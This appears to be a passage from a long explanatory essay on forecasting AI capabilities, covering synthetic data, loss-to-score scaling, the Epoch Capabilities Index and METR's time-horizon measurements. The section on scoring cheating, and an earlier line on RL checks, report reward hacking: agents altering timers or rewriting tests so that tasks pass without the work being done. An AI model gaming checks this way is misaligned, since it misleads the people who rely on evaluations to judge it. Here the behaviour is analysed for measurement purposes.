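Results with a stronger outside rewriter are harder to interpret, because some of the benefit may come from what the rewriter learned in its own training. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document in a 200-million-token collection 32 times. The gain levelled off at the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text. Having Llama insert reasoning between the parts of each document instead raised it to 1.80. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*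 (2026) reports a much larger gain, up to 5.2 times the effective tokens of plain repetition, in models of up to 2 billion parameters that had a tenth of the text they ideally needed.

Training on model output can also make models worse. Suppose a model's output leaves out some of the rarer things that people write. A new model trained only on this output can't learn them, and its own output will probably be narrower still. Over several generations the text becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic, which is known as model collapse.

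Mixing in human text reduces the danger. In one 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model clearly outperformed the first. According to Roberts and colleagues' summary, Kang and colleagues got the best results when about 30% of the text was synthetic, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. Synthetic data has worked especially well in mathematics, programming and games, where developers can automatically check the output and discard errors.

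### The shortage of tasks for agents

Most web text lacks the step-by-step records of work that agents need to learn from. A web page may give the finished program or the final report, but it rarely includes every command, failed attempt and correction along the way. Developers therefore train agents with RL in environments, which each combine a place to act, a task and a way to check the result. A software environment could consist of a copy of a code repository, a bug to fix, and tests that pass only once the bug is gone.

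Such checks are easy to find in programming and mathematics. It's much harder to write a check for whether a market analysis is sound or a research project was worth doing. If a check has loopholes, the agent may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task. A realistic task that takes a skilled person a month is also likely to cost far more to build and test than one that takes ten minutes, so environments may get more expensive just as agents become ready for longer tasks.

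OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments, according to Epoch AI, and Surge AI, a training data supplier, has had revenue of more than \$1 billion. These totals don't separate environments from other data, so they don't show what an environment costs or whether supply is keeping up with demand. Some developers also include agentic data in pretraining. A.X K2's developers substantially increased the share of software engineering data and tool-use records, and used models to generate some of the agentic data, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

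### What a shortage would do to a forecast

If developers ran out of text and kept spending on pretraining anyway, the return on compute would fall gradually. Suppose that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were all the text in the world, and that developers put all further compute into larger models trained on a single pass. The refitted Chinchilla formula then gives these cuts in reducible loss:

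| Increase in compute | Text grows with compute | Text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 34% | 29% |
| Second tenfold | 34% | 18% |
| Third tenfold | 34% | 10% |

At fivefold growth a year, each row represents about 17 months of growth. After the first 17 months, the loss is only 0.008 higher than it would be with unlimited text, which outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Repeating and rewriting text would soften the early decline, while overfitting could make the later decline steeper.

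Developers probably wouldn't keep the same training mixture through all three rows. Once pretraining returned less than RL, they would move compute to RL, perhaps within a single generation of models, and the return on total compute could end up higher or lower than before. Progress would then depend more on the supply of good RL environments, which a count of FLOP doesn't measure. If environments were plentiful, time horizons could lengthen quickly even while compute grew slowly. A shortage could stall them even if compute kept growing fivefold a year.

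## From lower prediction error to higher test scores

A developer can lower a model's loss exactly as planned and still not know what the model will be able to do. For most models, the closest measure of ability is a score on benchmarks such as MMLU, and these scores have been much harder to predict than loss.

The usual method takes two steps. A forecaster fits a scaling law to small models, predicts the loss of a larger one, and then uses a second curve to convert that loss into a score. The second curve is S-shaped because scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four choices per question, a model that guesses gets about 25%, and no model can get more than 100%, so the curve is flat at both ends and rises in between. One such curve is

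$$\text{score} = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing, $L$ is the loss, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives losses of 1.97, 1.92, 1.89 and 1.86 at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute. On an invented test with $g = 0.25$, $L_0 = 1.89$ and $k = 60$, models with these losses would score 26%, 36%, 63% and 89%. Each drop in loss is smaller than the one before, but the last two raise the score most. Someone who had tested only the first two models could fit many S-curves to their scores, with widely different predictions for the third.

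Researchers haven't settled on which loss to use to link compute to test scores. Many use the loss on general text, while Meta used a task-specific loss for Llama 3, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

### Sudden jumps in ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. If they are right, the two-step method would fail for some of the abilities that forecasters care about most.

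Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is $L$, its chance of getting that token right is $e^{-L}$. Suppose a test gives credit only when all $K$ tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of credit is $e^{-KL}$. For an answer of ten tokens:

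| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 0.6 | 54% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would most likely get 0 or 1 right and look equally hopeless, even though the second makes far fewer mistakes. The later models would then seem to acquire the ability from nowhere. (Errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves still look like the published ones.)

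"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 family models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, the ability appeared suddenly in the larger models. When the same outputs were scored by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring.

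Then they looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which other researchers had reported emergence. In a set of hand-labelled cases, only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. They could also produce apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

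Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought this didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Strict scoring is often what matters, because a program with one wrong character may not run at all. But forecasters can still use the metric argument. If they measure the chance that small models get each token right, they can estimate when models will start to get whole answers right, long before any model passes the test.

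### Why smooth improvement can still be hard to predict

That approach works less well for multiple-choice tests, where a model's score also depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. If a larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%, it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did.

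In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much converting a model's probabilities into test scores weakens their correlation with training compute. They ran five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated the correlation for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the choices, that share fell to 40%. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

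The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities a model assigns, didn't solve the problem. Using it had made jumps in scores disappear in the 2023 experiments. In the 2024 experiments it tracked compute more closely than accuracy did, but no more closely than the probability share from which it is calculated, because it still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting separate scaling laws for those probabilities, which might eventually make scores on these tests predictable.

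These correlations are for single questions, however. A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and some of the noise averages out across them, so the overall score should be easier to predict than any one answer.

### How often scores follow loss

The best-known figure for whole tasks comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho. They went back to results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, and checked whether each task fitted a simple relation between loss and score:

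$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here $y$ is the score, $x$ measures the model's error on text held out of training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. If the relation holds, a plot of the score against $e^{cx}$ is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to a straight line. As the error fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

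Some of the remaining 61% may still be predictable. A task that follows a smooth S-curve doesn't count towards the 39%, but a forecaster with the right S-curve could predict it. The right curve is hard to find before the scores start to rise sharply.

Some of the irregularity also comes from how the experiments were set up. A second set of results, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, included ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the first set of models got better and then worse, or the reverse, while the second improved cleanly. The two teams had offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the second set showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might overcome such difficulties.

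Their most awkward finding for the two-step method is that the relationship between loss and test scores depends on the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions about conversations. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did. Neither text is obviously the right choice, and a forecaster could get opposite answers from the same models.

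That reversal came from comparing models trained on different text. Loss may be a much better guide to capabilities when the training text is the same. *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper on tuning small models, assumes what it calls the perplexity-capability correspondence, a result it credits to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). According to this correspondence, two models that learned from the same data and have equal loss also have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, or how they divide text into tokens.

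This is compatible with the 39% result, which the 2026 paper cites. We can know that two models with a loss of 1.9 will get the same score without knowing what either would get at 1.8. The correspondence between loss and scores is most useful for judging new methods. If a new architecture reaches the old loss with a quarter of the compute, it should also reach the old abilities with that much compute.

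Developers rarely keep the training data fixed. They filter it differently, add more code or synthetic text, and train the model further with reinforcement learning. Each change can alter how loss relates to test scores, so a curve fitted to one generation of models may be wrong for the next, even if the scaling law predicts loss perfectly.

### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

Another option is to predict scores on difficult tests from scores on easier ones, without using the loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The scores were so strongly correlated that three underlying factors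 explained about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80%. The second mostly reflected reasoning and the third programming.

They then related these factors to compute and to harder tasks:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{error} = \sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha)$$

$S$ holds a model's three factor values, $C$ is its training compute, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each model family $f$, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task and are the same for all families. Two families can therefore need very different amounts of compute to reach the same ability, but at that ability they should do equally well on the harder task.

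Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. Several tasks that other researchers had called emergent followed smooth S-curves, and the curves extended well to larger models. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still predicted performance well on the tasks the team had called predictable.

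They predicted agent scores in the same way, using two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The curves accurately predicted the scores of the held-out models, but these were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agents were also far weaker than today's, and later forecasts of agent benchmarks are a better test of the method.

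The stability of returns on compute depends mainly on $\theta_f$, the gain in each factor for a given percentage increase in compute. Within a model family, the general factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute ($R^2$ above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), so returns looked stable as long as the training recipe stayed the same. But the next frontier model usually comes from a new recipe, and forecasters can't infer its $\theta_f$ from older families.

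### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers have to join old benchmarks to new ones to track progress for longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to do this that became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

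$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability (not compute) of model $m$, and becomes its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. For example, WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

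The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using the values that best fit all the scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because it can be compared with other models through the benchmarks they share.

Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, saying in *Our latest work* that this would give better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models. The new version first assumes that every capability and difficulty within a wide range is equally likely, then uses the scores to narrow the range. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark's results are, so that erratic benchmarks have less influence. To qualify, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of how capable it is.

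Each model's result is a probability distribution, and Epoch AI publishes its mean and a 90% interval. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty and every other interval is relative to them. The intervals can be wide. In an earlier table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

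An index that pools dozens of benchmarks is less sensitive to the quirks of any one, but it can still mislead if developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI says this may make the index overestimate some models, and that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI gives two rates for the ECI, 14 points a year since the first reasoning models and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, the best model would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months, but at the slower rate it would take more than two years.

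Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout. If so, faster growth in compute doesn't explain the difference, and the two rates equal 20 and about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

These aren't strictly returns on training compute, because reasoning is a new method and also uses more inference compute. The return with algorithms held fixed could have been stable throughout. But outsiders see only how much capability has risen alongside training compute, and that relationship changed.

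Missing such a change leads to large forecast errors. Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 had expected the best score to rise by 6 points a year, and it rose by 14. After two years the forecast would have been 16 points too low. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so at that rate the actual time horizon would be about nine times as long as forecast.

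It's less clear that reasoning models caused the break. The rate of 6 points a year is for non-reasoning models, which may have improved slowly partly because developers were putting their best work into reasoning. Using the best score from any type of model, Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch says the change roughly coincides with their rise and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The record before the break is also short, because Epoch left out models from before 2023. A team member explained in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the data for those models were sparse and the estimates could be misleading.

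Two years of steady progress at the new rate look more like a lasting change in the slope than a one-time gain from a new method, but a series of one-time gains would look the same. If each increase in reinforcement learning produced such a gain, the index could rise in a straight line until further increases became expensive.

### Whether a point on the index means anything

All of this treats an ECI point as a fixed amount of capability, and there's a serious objection to that. The formula can be rewritten so that it predicts exactly the same scores on a completely different scale. Define $X_m = 2^{C_m/5}$ and $Y_b = 2^{D_b/5}$, so that $X$ doubles whenever the ECI rises by 5 points. The formula becomes

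$$\text{expected score} = \frac{X_m^{\,a_b}}{X_m^{\,a_b} + Y_b^{\,a_b}}, \qquad a_b = \frac{5\alpha_b}{\ln 2}$$

This rescaling leaves every model's expected score on every benchmark unchanged, but it turns a rise of 14 points a year, a straight line on the ECI scale, into exponential growth of about sevenfold a year. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, so we can't tell from the straight line whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

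Epoch AI answers that the ECI is linear in the sense that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It accepts that other quantities people care about, such as the time horizon, needn't be linear in ECI points. It also says that a slope means nothing by itself, but a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. The method uses no information about release dates or compute, so the straight line isn't built into the index.

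The claim that gains are equally impressive depends on the S-curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 73% to 88% on the same benchmark. This way of comparing gains is a convention, and someone who found the last few percent of a test much harder could reasonably choose another.

The point about changes in slope is stronger, at least for sudden changes. Suppose progress goes overnight from 6 to 14 points a year. Growth just after the change is $14/6$ times as fast as growth just before, on the $X$ scale and on any other smooth rescaling. But stretching the lower part of the scale can turn a gradual speed-up into a straight line. So the choice of units can't explain the 2024 break if it was as sharp as the estimates suggest.

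It does make the comparison with METR's data more puzzling. If the time horizon were the ECI on another smooth scale, the two should speed up by the same percentage at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and the time horizon by 40% in October, and considers these estimates consistent. Noise might explain the gap. The index's benchmarks may also have added to its acceleration. If the benchmarks that became informative in 2024 favoured mathematics and programming more than the older ones had, models trained to reason would have climbed the index faster than they improved at other work.

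The choice of scale matters most when a forecaster extends a trend, since a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Forecasters can test which line to trust by predicting something that has meaning apart from the scale, such as whether a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

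## How the length of tasks agents can complete is measured

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little outside the index. METR's time horizon is easier to understand because it is measured in hours of human work, but it is also easy to misread. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon fails half the time at tasks that take a human twelve hours. People sometimes think it can do any job that takes up to twelve hours. In a later post for METR, one of the original paper's main authors rejects this reading because of that failure rate, and because some work is only worth handing over at a success rate of 98% or more.

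### From human times to a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

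Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. When METR introduced the method in 2025, it found that the time human experts took was a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. So METR fits a curve for each model in which success depends only on length. METR (2026) gives the formula in an analysis of its own modelling choices, and it can be written as

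$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so a family of four similar tasks counts twice as much as a single task, instead of four times as much.

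The 50% horizon is $h$ itself. Setting $p$ to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

Here is an invented agent that makes 100 attempts at each of five task lengths:

| Task length | Successes in 100 attempts | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 95 | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 85 | 81% |
| 2 hours | 40 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25 | 19% |
| 32 hours | 5 | 5% |

The best fit has $\beta \approx 1.03$ and a 50% horizon of $h$ = 2 hours. The agent completed only 40% of the two-hour tasks, but the fit also depends on its results at every other length. The 80% horizon is $120 \times 4^{-1/1.03} \approx 31$ minutes.

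Since both horizons come from the same two numbers, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Suppose the agent had passed 15 more of the 8-hour attempts and 15 more of the 32-hour ones, with everything else unchanged. Its 50% horizon would rise to about 3.3 hours, but its 80% horizon would fall to 28 minutes, because the curve has become flatter. The agent would look less reliable on short tasks without having failed a single extra one. (How far apart the two horizons ought to be depends on how errors build up over a long task.)

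### The measurements so far

METR's 2025 paper estimated the seven-month doubling time from 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and called the update Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The table shows five of these estimates, followed by METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
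| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The January values for recent models are somewhat too high because METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves. This flattened all the curves slightly and raised the strongest models' 50% horizons. METR removed the penalty in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure already reflects this correction.

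The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and on which tasks METR uses:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In one year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of running them on the new tasks.

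The second row is the most relevant to whether the rate is stable. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the two sets of tasks measure slightly different trends.

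An independent analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's figure of 131 days. Its author doubts that the data can show whether the growth is exponential or follows some other curve.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026. Their update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, mainly on work that a program can check, while models remain weaker at work that requires judgment.

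### Why a single horizon is so uncertain

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By early 2026 it was running out of longer tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in time horizons during those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

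Adding more long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had times from successful human attempts for only 5 of the 31, and researchers estimated the lengths of the other 26. No task in that version is longer than 30 hours.

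Failures on mid-length tasks can also affect the estimate. METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, yet the model succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every attempt at the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole curve.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many that someone took unusually long to complete or that a researcher overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything between no change and a 60% cut. The same correction would probably raise 80% horizons.

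Even the choice of curve has a large effect on the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail trivial ones, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Across a range of reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for this model varies by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

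About 15% of the tasks METR uses are public, so a developer could in principle train on them. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at three of these tasks that its predecessor often failed, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model is also good at similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

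### Which errors change the rate

Most of these problems affect the doubling time much less. If every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is half its published value, but horizons still take the same time to double.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the time humans take on each task through to the final results. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. Counting those failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

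An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't settle. If those people work twice as fast as the people who did the short tasks, the best models' horizons are too low by a factor of two compared with those of older models. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled 7.7 times, so one missed doubling would make the true rate about 13% faster. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 it doubled 3.6 times, so one missed doubling would make the rate 28% faster. If METR's researchers instead overestimated how long the long tasks take, recent growth would be slower than it looks by a similar amount. According to METR's post on the measure's limitations, Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has raised this as a reason to doubt how much progress sped up in 2025.

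Measured growth may also be distorted if difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. METR assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1, from that December, had one of about 40 minutes. The best models therefore crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024, when a modest improvement in ability could have produced a large jump in the horizon. This might explain some of the fast growth measured since 2024, but it can't easily explain the growth from one hour to twelve, which came after the models had passed that range.

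Tasks of equal length also differ in how hard they are for AI, and METR's curve doesn't model this. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, hard tasks lower a horizon more than easy ones raise it, so the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Correcting them moves the predicted dates by no more than about a year, because the correction also lowers the whole trend line.

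### How to count cheating

Some agents pass a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might alter the timer, or one asked to fix a bug might rewrite the test that detects it. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53. A common reason was that a task was easy to reward-hack.

METR can't anticipate every loophole, so it also has to decide how to score the cheating it finds. For a strong agent this decision can matter more than all the others. Here is another invented agent, which cheats in 20 of its 100 attempts at 8-hour tasks and in 40 of its 100 attempts at 32-hour tasks:

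| Task length | Success if cheating passes | Success if cheating fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 95% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 85% | 85% |
| 8 hours | 75% | 55% |
| 32 hours | 60% | 20% |
| **50% horizon** | **85 hours** | **9 hours** |

Counting the agent's 60 cheating attempts as successes keeps its success rate at or above 50% on every task in the collection, so the horizon comes from extending a shallow curve far beyond the longest task. Counting them as failures makes the curve cross 50% within the range of the tasks. Excluding them gives a horizon of about 18 hours.

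It isn't obvious how to score runs in which an agent cheats. Cheating doesn't show whether the agent can do the task, and it might have done the work honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. Someone who wants to know what the agent would do for an employer today should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what it could do if it tried might prefer a higher figure. The scoring rule can also distort the trend, since a model that cheats more than its predecessors will appear either to improve sharply or to stall, depending on the rule.

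### Work that a program can't grade

Critics also object that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measure indicates almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on differences that METR listed in its original paper. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few tasks.

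Witkin also thinks that METR timed far too few people and drew too many of them from its own network. This is a fair criticism of the time horizons, but for the reasons above it matters less for the doubling time. The objection about realism is harder to answer, because agents might be improving at a different rate on real work.

There is good evidence that the horizon varies widely between kinds of work. METR applied the same method to other fields and found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. A factor of 100 is nearly seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by more than two years.

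The speed-up in 2024 may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found it mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks harder to verify. METR has a related problem, because developers can train on any task that a program can grade.

In its November update, METR tried to measure judgment more directly. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The bar is presumably lower than what a METR researcher would want to use. In another exercise, models scored philosophical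 arguments and did worse than people.

Models therefore appear to be improving at judgment but remain below a professional standard. The six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work also fell below that standard. Neither exercise yields a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish.

### Horizons inside AI companies

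Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* is the strongest attempt to show that real work follows a different trend. OpenAI and Google have published how often their own staff's AI agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Naam derives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google from these figures. He raises the OpenAI figure above what the company's data directly imply to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

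For comparison, Naam estimates the horizons METR's method would give for such models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show growth.

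OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures that allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October were more successful at the longer tasks than agents in March had been at tasks half as long. If each band stands for its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula can be fitted to the two points for each month:

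| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's level for October looks about right, but his conclusion about growth depends heavily on his choice of 80%. Like the invented agent that improved only on long tasks, OpenAI's agents gained most where they had been weakest, so the curve became flatter.

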